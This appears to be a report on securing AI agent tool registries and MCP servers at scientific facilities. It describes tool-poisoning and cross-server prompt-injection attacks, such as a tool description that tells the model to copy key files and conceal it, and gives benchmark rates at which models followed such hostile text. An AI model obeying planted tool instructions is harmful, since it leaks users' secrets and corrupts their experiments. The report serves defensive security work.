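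Passwords and access keys need separate treatment, because a model can reveal anything in its context. Du and colleagues recommend keeping them inside the service that uses them. An agent searching the logbook would send its query to a logbook tool, which would log in with its own credentials and return the results. The agent would never hold the password, so a prompt injection could not make the agent reveal it.

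These measures work only if they are configured well. Bubblewrap enforces whatever configuration it receives, and an administrator who makes the whole home folder visible has lost most of the benefit. Du and colleagues therefore want facilities to treat the configuration as security-critical code. Run-time isolation thus still requires reviewers, but it gives them something smaller and more stable to review.

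Isolation also doesn't prevent conflicts between two legitimate programs that try to move the same motor. Du and colleagues propose preventing these with a common lock on each instrument. Only the lock's holder can change the instrument's state, while other requests wait or fail. The lock records its owner, expires safely if the owner crashes, and lets an operator take control. It has to cover agents, notebooks, scripts and graphical programs, because a lock inside one harness cannot stop a command from outside it.

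The Bluesky Queue Server, which runs scans at many of the facility's beamlines, shows how hard full coverage is. It performs one operation at a time, so BAIT MCP cannot move a motor during a scan. But it cannot detect or block commands that bypass it, such as when a scientist moves the motor from another program. Du and colleagues therefore want the lock in the control layer or firmware, at the closest point to the hardware that all these programs share.

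The accelerator is even harder to divide up because it has one control system, with a few million channels, and every beamline depends on it. Osprey, the agent platform used there, checks each write but does not yet resolve conflicts between agents that try to use the same subsystem. This has not caused practical problems so far, because most of the work is read-only and agents change settings only within well-defined measurements. That record is encouraging, but the riskiest functions have been used only lightly.

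### Capability checks for each call

A firmware limit protects the instrument no matter who sends the command, but it cannot distinguish one user's agent from another's. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose a control layer that can make this distinction. It would manage agents much as an operating system manages programs, and would require ordinary code to approve every tool call.

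The approval depends on a capability, a limited and revocable permission. It states which tool an agent may call, on which resources, with what range of arguments, during what period and whether a person must agree. A visiting scientist's agent might receive this one:

| Part of the capability | Imaginary permission |
|---|---|
| Tool | `aps2idd.acquire_image` |
| Resource | The sample mounted at beamline 2-ID-D |
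| Arguments | Width up to 200 micrometres, step of at least 0.5 |
| Period | 09:00 on Tuesday to 09:00 on Thursday |
| Human approval | Required for widths above 100 micrometres |

The tool's schema allows a width of 500 micrometres and a step of 0.2, so a call with those values would pass the schema check. The control layer would still refuse it because this agent's permission is narrower. It would also refuse an ordinary scan at 09:05 on Thursday. When the rules are unclear, it refuses by default.

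Sharma and Shah describe a fixed sequence of steps for each tool call. The control layer validates the arguments, then checks the agent's permissions, the risk of sending out sensitive data and any limits on cost or frequency. If the call passes, the tool runs in an isolated environment. The layer then checks the output and writes a permanent record that includes the reason for its decision. The model's reasoning can vary between runs, but the same request under the same conditions should always get the same decision.

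APEXA, an assistant at the Advanced Photon Source for analysing X-ray diffraction data, already uses a simple version of this idea. It has 60 tools on three servers and divides its work among five specialist agents, each of which has access only to the tools for its own job. For example, the agent that moves motors cannot call the tools that overwrite files, whatever instructions it receives.

The proposed control layer would work only if agents could not bypass it. Sharma and Shah want operating-system and network controls to force every call through it, but they acknowledge that the necessary Linux policies are complex and easy to get wrong. The layer would also become a target, because an attacker who took over the part that grants capabilities could authorise calls across the whole facility, much as an attacker with a stolen administrator's password could corrupt a central registry.

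Refusing a call can also be unsafe. Sharma and Shah recommend blocking actions with side effects when the policy or logging system fails. If either failed while a shutter was open, the agent's request to close it might be blocked, and the sample would stay in the beam. The hardware therefore needs its own rule for returning to a safe state. Sharma and Shah have published a design without experiments, so they have yet to test how it handles problems of this kind in a working system.

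### What a permitted tool can still do

Run-time limits are weakest against a tool that misuses access it needs. An imaging tool has to expose the sample to X-rays. A hostile or faulty version could ruin a delicate sample by scanning the same spot 50 times, even if each scan stayed within the exposure limit. A data-transfer tool has to read files and contact an approved storage service. It could copy unpublished results to an attacker's account on that service, and the allowlist would not block the transfer because the service's address is approved.

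Sharma and Shah concede that actions that are harmless one by one can add up to damage. They suggest judging each call against the agent's history, but recognising a suspicious pattern may require statistical classifiers, which bring back the uncertainty that fixed rules were supposed to remove. Some cases are easier than Sharma and Shah imply. A facility could use a simple counter to track each sample's total exposure and stop at a limit, but there is no comparable counter for confidential information leaving in small pieces.

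Run-time limits may not stop a tool from returning false data. A tool could return an image of the wrong region, or smooth away a feature the scientist was looking for. The gateway, Bubblewrap and the lock could all work as intended and still miss this, because the tool would not have moved a motor too far or opened a forbidden file. The control layer could check the image's size and format, but it could not detect a false image without the true one to compare it with. This may be the worst outcome for a research facility, because a false result is less obvious than a damaged motor and can end up in a published paper.

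The best defence is evidence that does not come from the suspect tool. Du and colleagues want analysis tools to return plots, fitted values and assumptions that an expert can inspect, and they note that a command can finish without having the intended effect. Scientists could also image a reference sample with a known pattern and compare the tool's result with one from the beamline's own software. This would catch a consistent fault, but a malicious tool that recognised the reference sample could behave well during the test, and only someone who read its code would be likely to find out. A registry with careful reviewers therefore has an advantage here over any run-time limit.

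### Where the three positions part

A facility can review tools in its own registry, draw candidates from the open directory and limit what they do at run time. Staff time is scarce, however, and the three positions give different advice on where to spend it. The right choice depends on several questions of fact:

- How often does a hostile tool definition change what an agent does? If models usually ignore such text, users of an open directory run little risk by connecting a server that nobody has vetted. If models often follow it, someone needs to read the definitions first, or the run-time limits will have to contain the results.
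- Do harmful changes arrive after a tool has passed review, and does version control catch them? A facility registry depends on the approved version staying in use. Supporters of run-time limits expect some changes to get past it, especially on remote servers.
- How many bad tools do test sandboxes and reviewers find before release? The workshop's proposal needs central review to be clearly better than what beamlines manage separately.
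- Do downstream catalogues and users really vet tools? The open directory's division of labour fails if each assumes that another has done the work.
- How much harm fits inside the access that a useful tool needs? If it is small, a facility can tolerate a poor registry. If false data and leaks through approved services are common, it cannot.
- Does a facility-run inference service keep its users' data apart? The workshop wants facilities to operate such services, and run-time limits leave the connection to them open. The official registry's design does not address the matter.
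- How much does the choice of model affect mistakes and obedience to hostile text? A large difference would make the model part of the facility's security, alongside its registry and its locks.

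## How shared tool definitions are attacked

A tool's description goes into the prompt of every model that uses the tool, so whoever writes the description can put instructions in all of those prompts. A shared registry could spread one hostile change to every facility, but it could also let one administrator withdraw the tool from all of them. Which effect matters more depends on how often attacks succeed and how long they go unnoticed.

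### Instructions in a definition

Tool poisoning works because models are meant to follow tool descriptions. A legitimate description might include an instruction to align the sample first, and an attacker can add a malicious instruction in the same style.

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an example tool that adds two numbers. Its schema has a third argument, a text field with a harmless name. The tool's description includes instructions to first read certain configuration and key files, copy their contents into that field and not mention doing so. If the model follows them, the harness sends the secrets to the tool server as part of an ordinary call, and the user gets the correct sum. A list of approved network addresses would not stop this, because the data goes only to a server that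 the user has already connected.

Other hostile descriptions influence which tool the model picks. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists descriptions that present a tool as preferred or more secure than its rivals. A reviewer may find such descriptions hard to judge because honest developers praise their tools too.

Attackers can also put instructions in the description of a single argument or in an annotation. One attack, ShareLock, spreads its instructions over several descriptions, according to *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026). A reviewer who read those descriptions one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

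### When one server's text affects another server's tool

The harness puts the definitions from all connected servers into the same prompt, so text from one server can change how the model uses a tool from another. Suppose a facility has reviewed the imaginary tool `aps2idd.acquire_image`, and a visiting scientist also connects a public file converter. The converter's description includes a false claim that its format needs images scanned with a coarse step. The model may then request a coarse scan from the beamline tool, even if it never calls the converter. The beamline server receives a valid call from an authorised agent, and its code and definition have not changed since the review.

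A registry that approves tools one by one does not prevent this, because the dangerous combination arises in the scientist's harness. The facility would also have to stop the harness from connecting to outside servers, or give instrument control to a separate agent with its own short list of tools. APEXA, which is divided into specialist agents, partly follows the second approach.

Duplicate tool names can cause a similar problem. If two servers both offer a tool called `read_file`, a harness that keeps only one might keep the attacker's. Adding the server's name to the tool's name, as Codex CLI does, lets the software distinguish the two, but the model still has to choose between them, and a hostile description can influence that choice.

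### How often the attacks work

The best-known early test was MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark that tried 1,312 hostile test cases on 20 models, using 45 working tool servers with 353 tools. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of the results, the attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still less than 3% of the time. MCPTox counted an attack as successful if the model produced the tool call the attacker wanted, whether or not the call was executed.

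In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) executed the agents' tool calls. In July 2026 they tested 18 models with 11 agent frameworks (software kits for building harnesses) and with one set-up that had no framework. Each run connected the agent to two tool servers. One was legitimate and offered five tools for handling files and web requests. The other supplied text containing one of 45 attacks. The agent then received a harmless user request. The researchers planted a fake secret in the agent's files and ran a web server to record any attempt to contact the attacker's address.

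The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, or 22.9%. This figure covers several degrees of harm:

- In 255 runs (2.8%), the planted secret reached the researchers' web server.
- In another 487 runs (5.3%), the agent contacted that server without sending the secret.
- In the other 1,371 runs (14.9%), the agent made a call the attacker wanted but no request reached the web server.

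In 1,067 runs, most of the last group, the agent put the attacker's address into a call to one of the hostile server's own tools. These tools only recorded the call, but a real attacker could have made them do the sending. In another 290 runs, the agent only read a planted file. The rate of real leaks would therefore probably be well above 2.8% but below 22.9%.

All 742 runs that contacted the web server did so through the legitimate server's web tools. Text on another server had led the agent to use those tools against the user, so a separate review of the legitimate server would have found nothing to fix.

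Results varied enormously by model. The table gives ten of the 18.

| Model | Developer | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
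| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 201 of 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 235 of 533 | 44.1% |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 runs, citing the hostile description. This differs greatly from the refusal rates in MCPTox, although the two tests used different attacks. However, newer models are not always safer. Mistral Large 3 followed hostile text about twice as often as Mistral Large 2. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

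The wording of an attack also affected how often it worked. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement worked 66% of the time. Registry reviewers who read only English could also miss them. An attack on how the model fills in a tool's arguments succeeded in 51.9% of runs, but this was a single scenario. In another scenario, the attack hid its instructions in invisible characters and failed in all 209 runs.

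### What the averages leave out

A facility can learn little from an average over 45 attacks about how well the best attack would work on its own model. An attacker can try many descriptions in private and publish the one that works. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations got the same verdict and the overall success rate barely changed, which implies that roughly 85% or more of the successful attacks worked again. If a facility's users all share one inference service and model, a description that works against one user will probably work against many.

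The tests may also make some models look more secure than they are. The attacks came from published techniques, so developers could have trained their models to resist similar ones. Each test was a single request, whereas an agent at a beamline might work for hours. The study did not include Google's Gemini models or any model released since July.

Its scenarios also mostly involved stealing data, which is a recognisable crime. A model that refuses to send away a password may still accept a false statement about the right step size, because it looks like ordinary technical advice. No figure exists for how often that would work, but a facility could measure it by running the same kind of test with a simulated instrument and counting the altered scans.

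The two studies disagree about how much the harness matters. Huang and colleagues tested seven harnesses against four attacks in November 2025. Five of the seven passed tool definitions to the model without checking them for hostile text. They concluded that the choice of harness matters more than the choice of model. But most of the harnesses ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the experiment could not show how much changing the model would matter.

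Shaikh and Montaruli varied both the model and the harness, and found that nine of their 12 harness set-ups had overall attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. None of the 12 deliberately checked tool descriptions. The harness could still make a difference to a particular model, as the rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine set-ups. The study did not test finished applications with approval screens, where the harness has more chance to help. A facility should therefore test the exact pair of model and harness it plans to use.

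Attacks succeeded only 16.6% of the time against one framework, Pydantic AI, because it rejects two tools with the same name. Fourteen of the 45 attacks reused a legitimate tool's name, so they failed before reaching the model. Without those runs, the success rate would be 25%, much like the other frameworks' rates. Five other frameworks could not load both tools, so the researchers merged the lists themselves and kept the hostile version. This favoured the attacker, so the overall rate for those five may be somewhat high. Rejecting duplicate names is a simple rule that a facility could apply in both its registry and its harnesses.

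### Why the approval screen can mislead

Some harnesses, including Cline, show a tool's description when the user sets up a server but leave it out of the approval screen when the agent asks to call the tool. Having seen the description at setup is little help when the request comes weeks later.

Users may see only part of the call itself. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline display every argument, but users must scroll sideways to read long values. In the addition example, the two numbers would be visible and the stolen text could be off the edge of the screen. People who approve dozens of calls a day are unlikely to scroll through each one.

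Even a full display can differ from what the model receives. Some Unicode characters have no visible form, so a screen may show a short, harmless description while the harness passes a longer one to the model. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined this gap with three independent server implementations. Shaikh and Montaruli tested invisible text once, and the attack failed, so it may currently matter less than the plainer attacks. A registry could automatically reject invisible characters or show reviewers a marker wherever one occurs.

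Cross-server attacks are harder to spot on an approval screen. In the example with the file converter, the scientist would see a request from the facility's own imaging tool, with a valid step size. To reject it, the scientist would have to know that a different tool's description had influenced the step size.

Maintainers of the software between the server and the model mostly expect someone else to handle these attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. In response to a report about definitions that change after approval, the maintainers of MCP's software kit pointed to "host-side review of tool calls". LangChain's maintainers said their framework is meant to pass on information unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, regard a connected server as one the user has chosen to trust.

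Each of these positions is reasonable on its own, but together they leave nobody to read the definition. Most of the 41 products in *When Neither Side Confirms* have no approval step by default, so the review that MCP's maintainers rely on often doesn't happen. This is the strongest argument for a curated registry, whose staff would read definitions as part of their job.

### Names that look official

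A scientist who searches a catalogue often has little to go on except a tool's name and popularity, and attackers can fake both.

ClawHub is a registry of plugins and skills for the OpenClaw agent. Many of its plugin names begin with a scope, such as `@openclaw/`, which is supposed to identify the publisher. In June 2026, Manifold Security found 23 plugins under the official-looking scopes `@openclaw/` and `@clawhub/` that belonged to unrelated accounts. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that all 23 could run code and that one was named `@openclaw/security-gate`. Manifold reviewed them by hand and found nothing malicious.

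ClawHub already required the scope of a plugin's name to match the account that publishes it, according to OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*. But Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains that ClawHub had not reserved the official scopes for every package already published. Manifold reported the problem on 17 June, and by 19 June ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins and set up a process for disputes, according to HEAL Security.

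A curated registry that checked ownership at every submission would have stopped these plugins. The check needs no human judgement, and the official MCP Registry runs it on every new entry. A facility that imports older entries from elsewhere should check those too, because ClawHub's gap was in packages it had already accepted.

A tool with a look-alike name still passes an ownership check, so someone has to notice the resemblance. This is easier in a facility registry with 50 publishers than in a public registry with thousands.

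Popularity is also an unsafe guide, because attackers can fake it. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw that let any attacker push a skill to first place in ClawHub's rankings. In a separate campaign, attackers created fake tool servers on GitHub and made them look active and popular. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories appeared to be fakes created in batches. A bot had written nearly all of the recorded code changes. Developers who check stars and recent activity before installing a server, as GitHub's registry lets them do, would have found both on these repositories.

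### A trusted tool that turns hostile

An attacker can also publish something harmless, wait for people to adopt it and then change it. This happened in July 2026 to a family of skills on skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the attack in detail.

On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation called `getpaperclipai` and copied the whole source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool whose real organisation is `paperclipai`. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July, still identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installs. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide with a command to download and run a program from the attacker's website. The program searched more than 100 places where developers keep passwords, access keys and configuration files, and sent what it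 found to the attacker.

The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. They directed the agent to the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so someone who read only the main file would not have seen the command. The guide also called the attacker's copy the only supported way to install Paperclip, which steered agents away from the real package.

A malicious skill can do this without breaking into anything. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that such a skill can act with all the authority of the agent that loads it, including access to its files and logged-in accounts.

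A curated registry that pinned the skills to the clean copies of 5 July would have kept the new setup guide from its users until someone approved it. A careful reviewer might also have noticed the look-alike organisation on the first day. Checking ownership would not have helped, because the attacker owned the account.

However, pinning the skill would not have stopped the attacker from replacing the program, because the command downloaded it from a website each time. If a reviewer had approved a skill with such a command while the download was harmless, the pinned skill would still have run a malicious replacement. A facility could refuse any tool that downloads and runs code during use, or require the author to include that code in the reviewed package.

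The attacker also used the ordinary method of uploading hostile packages to the Python registry PyPI, but these were found much sooner than the skills, which stayed up for three weeks. A package uploaded on 13 July was found in under two hours, and another uploaded on 20 July was found within one. Many companies constantly scan PyPI for malicious code. The skills contained a written instruction to fetch the code, which is harder for such scanners to recognise.

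A remote server can change hands while its registry entry stays the same. OX Security, which sells software security products, examined 15,465 listings in five MCP registries and found that they led to 5,095 distinct hostnames. Its research team lead reports in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) that 2.3% of those hostnames no longer worked. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server and could answer with hostile tool definitions.

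A review at listing cannot prevent an attacker from buying a listed domain that expires later. A registry would need to test its listed addresses regularly and suspend those that stop working. Requiring proof of domain ownership might even help the attacker. Under the official MCP Registry's method, whoever controls the domain can set up a new key, so the buyer could presumably publish new versions under the old name.

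Reviewing a remote server's public repository doesn't protect the facility either, because the server may run different code, as the OX Security article points out. The facility could avoid both problems by running its own copy of the reviewed code, but this isn't possible for a service that only the vendor can operate.

### Code that runs before any tool call

Some attacks do not involve the model at all. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported tool servers that posed as helpers for two cryptocurrency exchanges. A user had to find one on GitHub, download it and add it to a harness such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. The harness then started the server, which it must do before it can retrieve the server's list of tools, and the server began installing malware in the background.

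In Apiiro's test on Windows, the server fetched its encrypted payload about 18 seconds after starting, before the agent had called any tool. One part of the malware stole data, and another watched for cryptocurrency addresses that the user copied and replaced them with the attacker's. The Hacker News reports that the attacker's addresses had received about $49,900, though some of this may not have come from victims. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) notes that asking the user to approve tool calls does not stop this attack, because the malware runs without a tool call. A model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not stop it either.

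Without using a registry, the attackers manipulated GitHub's search so that one of their repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might plausibly make. A curated registry would have protected a facility only if the facility's harnesses blocked unregistered servers from starting. Even then, a scientist who downloaded the server to a personal laptop would have been protected only if the laptop's own security software caught it.

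A registry's reviewer has to start a local server to see its live tool definitions, and starting the server in this case installs the malware. The review therefore has to take place on an isolated computer with no passwords on it. Someone also has to read the start-up code, since the tool definitions could be harmless. Isolating the server at run time would still limit which files the malware could reach.

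A server listed in a registry can still be malicious. Straiker, another security company, found a hostile copy of a server for Oura health rings in legitimate MCP registries. Attackers had promoted it through a network of fake GitHub accounts. OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP marketplaces. Nine accepted it without any review, and only GitHub's managed registry, which reviews submissions, blocked it. One test server is weak evidence of how GitHub would handle a subtler attack.

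### Does sharing spread harm or contain it?

Public catalogues contain many malicious entries, but the proportion is uncertain. In the first weeks after OpenClaw's release, about 17% of the skills that the security company Bitdefender analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* describes one group of 386 malicious skills, published over three days, that all used the same control server.

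By May 2026, researchers had scanned nearly 900,000 skills and judged just over 3,000 to be malicious. The malicious share had fallen from about 1% in March to a third of a percent, because the number of skills scanned had grown fifteenfold while the number judged malicious had grown fivefold. Paubox's *Researchers find thousands of malicious AI skills as technique spreads* emphasises the fivefold growth. Even at the lower rate, a facility that installed 50 skills at random would have about a 15% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. Facilities don't choose skills at random, though, and attackers work hard to make theirs look like the obvious choice.

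Sharing can multiply the harm from each of these attacks. Island's *AgentBaiting* found more than 800 malicious GitHub repositories that posed as skills or tool servers. These repositories appeared over 600 times in public registries and catalogues. Each listing gave users another way to find the malware, and each catalogue had to be cleaned up separately.

The skills.sh case shows that sharing can both spread an attack and help stop it. The counters for the hostile skills reached 1.7 million installs, though Zenity Labs warns that one user may account for many installs and that the number of victims is unknown. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The report would have helped much less if each user had received a private copy from a different source. The removal did not affect the copies that some people made.

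The hostile skills went unnoticed for about three weeks, then took half a day to remove. Earlier detection could have prevented most of the installs, while faster withdrawal would have made little difference. On PyPI, faster withdrawal may matter more. One hostile package was discovered within two hours on 13 July, but PyPI recorded downloads of it until 26 July. Some of those downloads may have been automated copying, but finding a hostile package does not immediately stop people from getting it.

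For an attack that steals passwords the first time it runs, the number of sites harmed is roughly

*a* × (*D* + *W*),

up to the total number of sites. Here *a* is the number of sites that start using the hostile version each day, *D* is the number of days until someone detects it and *W* is the number of further days until the withdrawal takes effect everywhere. Sharing tends to raise *a*, because updates arrive together. It can lower *W*, because one decision covers everyone. It may also lower *D*, since more people use the same version and any of them can raise the alarm.

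In an invented example, ten facilities share a registry, and a hostile update takes ten days to detect and one more to withdraw. If the registry updates every site automatically, all ten run the hostile version on the first day, and the withdrawal comes too late to protect any of them. If the registry releases the update to one facility a week, the second receives it on day 7, and the withdrawal on day 11 protects the other eight. Without a registry, perhaps four of the ten would have downloaded the hostile version on their own. A shared registry can therefore be safer or less safe than having none, depending on how it releases updates.

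Slow releases delay security fixes. They may also raise *D*, because fewer people can notice a fault when only one facility is using the new version. An attacker can also write a tool that behaves well for a month.

Staged release does not work for remote servers because their operators can change the definitions for every user at once. The facility could cut off a hostile server only by blocking its address or making the facility's harnesses check the registry before each session.

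Withdrawing a faulty tool late still helps when the harm is false data. Suppose an imaging tool has been smoothing away small features for a month. If the registry records which version each beamline ran and when, staff can identify the affected experiments and warn the scientists before they publish. With ten separately installed copies, the facility might never be able to identify them all. This advantage of sharing depends more on keeping good records than on catching the fault early.

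A facility registry is likely to limit harm more than spread it if it holds updates for review, releases them in stages and can stop a tool that is already running. An automatically updated catalogue is likely to do the reverse. The evidence comes mostly from security companies, which benefit from alarming findings, and from attacks on software developers, and none of these incidents involved a scientific instrument.

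To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many separate sites ran the hostile version in each incident, and when it was released, detected, withdrawn and last used. Install counters provide none of this. Researchers would also need the same information about tools that people obtained on their own, for which there may be no record that anything went wrong.

Administrators of a facility registry could collect their own figures by releasing a harmless test version of a tool, announcing that it is bad, and timing how long the last beamline takes to stop running it. To estimate *D*, they could plant an obvious but harmless fault in one tool, without warning users, and time how long someone takes to report it. Staff could run both tests on a simulated instrument before the registry controls any real equipment.

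## Whether version control catches the changes that matter

A review covers a tool as it was when the reviewer looked at it. Drift is any later change, harmless or hostile, in what the tool or its server advertises or does. The usual defence is pinning, which means accepting only the exact version or content that the reviewer saw. A facility can pin a version number, a tool definition or the code itself, and each choice lets different changes through.

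### What a version number covers

Each published version of an entry in the official MCP Registry is permanent, but the publisher chooses its version string. The Model Context Protocol project recommends semantic versioning, in which going from 1.3.0 to 1.3.1 means a fix, to 1.4.0 a new feature, and to 2.0.0 a change that may break existing uses. Publishers may use almost any other format, and a publisher who rewrites every tool can still label the new version 1.3.1.

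A harness that always requests the latest version may not get the one its operator expects. If the registry cannot read a version string as a semantic version, it marks that version as the latest, so a release named `test-build` would displace 1.4.0. A publisher who corrects only the entry's text is supposed to number the correction something like 1.4.0-1. That number sorts before 1.4.0, so harnesses that follow the latest version will not receive the correction. A facility avoids both problems by requesting an exact version.

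How much of a server's code a registry entry fixes depends on where the server runs. According to Kraishan, 73.1% of the registry's version records name a software package and 35.9% give the address of a remote server. A package's exact version normally fixes the maintainer's own code, but installing the package may load newer copies of other packages. For a remote server, the entry fixes only the address.

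### Hashing a definition

A facility can pin the definition itself by storing a hash of it. The same definition can arrive with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, so the software first puts it in a standard form. For the imaginary tool `aps2idd.acquire_image`, sorting the fields alphabetically and removing the spaces between them gives one long line, broken here only to fit the page:

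```text
{"annotations":{"destructiveHint":false,"openWorldHint":false},
"description":"Scan a square region of the mounted sample and return an X-ray fluorescence image. Align the sample first.",
"inputSchema":{"additionalProperties":false,"properties":{
"step_um":{"minimum":0.2,"type":"number"},
"width_um":{"maximum":500,"minimum":1,"type":"number"},
"x_um":{"description":"Horizontal centre, in micrometres","type":"number"},
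"y_um":{"description":"Vertical centre, in micrometres","type":"number"}},
"required":["x_um","y_um","width_um","step_um"],"type":"object"},
"name":"aps2idd.acquire_image"}
```

A hash function turns this line into a short fingerprint. The usual choice, SHA-256, takes too many steps to do by hand, but a toy version can simply add up the standard numerical codes of all the characters (97 for "a", 98 for "b", 32 for a space and so on). The total for this line is 52,994. If the maintainer then changes "Align the sample first" to "Align the sample if needed", the total becomes 53,294. The harness compares the new total with the stored one, finds a mismatch and stops offering the tool until someone has read the new text.

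In the toy version, swapping the words "Horizontal" and "Vertical" leaves the total unchanged, even though the agent would then scan the wrong spot. SHA-256 would give a completely different result after the swap, and nobody knows a practical way to write two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash reveals changes only to the data it covers. The scanner mcp-scan used to hash only each tool's description, so it gave no warning when Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, changed only a tool's schema. A facility should hash each tool's whole definition. It should also hash the server's full list of tools, because a new tool's description can change how the model uses the old ones.

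Both descriptions must also be put in the same standard form before their hashes are compared. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a scanner that trimmed stray spaces from descriptions before hashing them. A later check skipped the trimming, and 34 of the 781 changes it reported were false alarms. Reviewers who see many false alarms will start to approve changes without reading them.

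### The same hash with different behaviour

A change to the server's code could keep the beam on each point for 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1 without altering the definition. The total would still be 52,994 and the SHA-256 hash would still match, but the same call would give the sample twice the dose.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found released software in which a tool's behavior changed while its definition stayed the same. Two versions of MCP's reference Git server define the tested tool identically, but the older version treated one argument as a command option and created a file, while the newer one rejected the call. One version of DBHub, a server for databases, altered a database in read-only mode, and a later version refused the same call. The newer version was safer in both cases, but a facility that watched only the definitions would have had no sign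 that it needed the update.

A hash of the code detects such changes in software that the facility runs itself. Kraishan recommends recording the package's digest, a hash of its contents. With a remote server, the facility can only send test calls and compare the replies. *ProbeID* proposes storing a set of calls and trusted replies when a tool is first approved, and later repeating a secret, random selection of the calls.

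What the method catches depends on which calls the reviewer stored. In one experiment with ten altered tools, two passed every time because none of the stored calls triggered the altered behaviour. In another, checking the tools reduced the number of tasks that used corrupted output from 15 of 16 to 9. The method also cannot detect a tool that returns the right answer but secretly copies the data elsewhere. At a beamline, each test call would use beam time, but a doubled exposure would probably show up as a brighter image of a reference sample.

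### Signed definitions and renewed approval

A hash shows that a definition has changed but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP in which tool providers sign their definitions. The provider keeps a private key and gives harness developers the matching public key. Each signed definition includes the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. When a definition arrives, the harness does the following:

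1. It checks the signature against the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. If it has never seen the tool, it asks the user for approval.
3. If the version is newer than the approved one, it asks again.
4. If the version is the same but the hash differs, it records possible tampering and asks again.
5. If the version is older, it follows a local rule to allow it, warn the user or block it.
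6. After approval, it stores the version, the hash and the permissions.

This would stop a stranger from passing off a copied definition as the provider's own. It does not show that the provider is honest, and someone who steals the private key can sign anything.

Version control can also miss changes in a tool's behaviour. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider alters the server to upload the user's financial documents while still calling it version 1.0. If the provider keeps sending the old definition, its signature remains valid and nothing triggers the harness to ask for approval again. As a partial remedy, they propose including a hash of the backend's API contract, a formal description of the requests the backend accepts. The hash would change if the contract added a new kind of request, but the beamline tool's contract would be the same whether the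 beam stayed on for 0.1 seconds or 0.2. The provider also supplies the hash, so a dishonest provider could keep sending the old one.

Providers would have to manage signing keys, harnesses would take longer to check each tool, and users would get more approval requests. Most of the benefit also depends on many providers and harness developers adopting the extension. A facility could get some of that benefit sooner by signing the definitions it has approved with its own key and having its harnesses accept only those.

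At the end of September 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight harnesses, software kits and scanners to see what happens when an approved tool's schema begins to accept more inputs. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for approval again. VS Code, for example, ties approval to the tool's name, so the approval remains valid however the schema changes. Vercel's software kit can report changed definitions, but only if developers turn the check on.

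### How many approvals pinning requires

Asking people to approve every change could wear them out. Ameur and colleagues measured this burden using 604 releases of 39 public tool servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They compared four rules for deciding when an existing tool needs new approval.

| When to ask again | Requests | What gets through without a request |
|---|---|---|
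| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | Changed behaviour |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 | Changed behaviour and descriptions |
| The new schema may allow something the old one did not | 645 | The same, plus stricter schemas |
| The change may break old calls | 617 | Changed behaviour and descriptions, plus 412 schema changes that allow more |

The rule with 645 requests is their own proposal. Under it, raising the beamline tool's maximum width from 500 micrometres to 1,000 would need approval, while lowering it to 300 would not. They developed the rule because an update can keep every old call working and still give the agent new powers. For example, version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, added an argument that lets the agent choose the command interpreter, and a safety rule written for one interpreter may not work for another.

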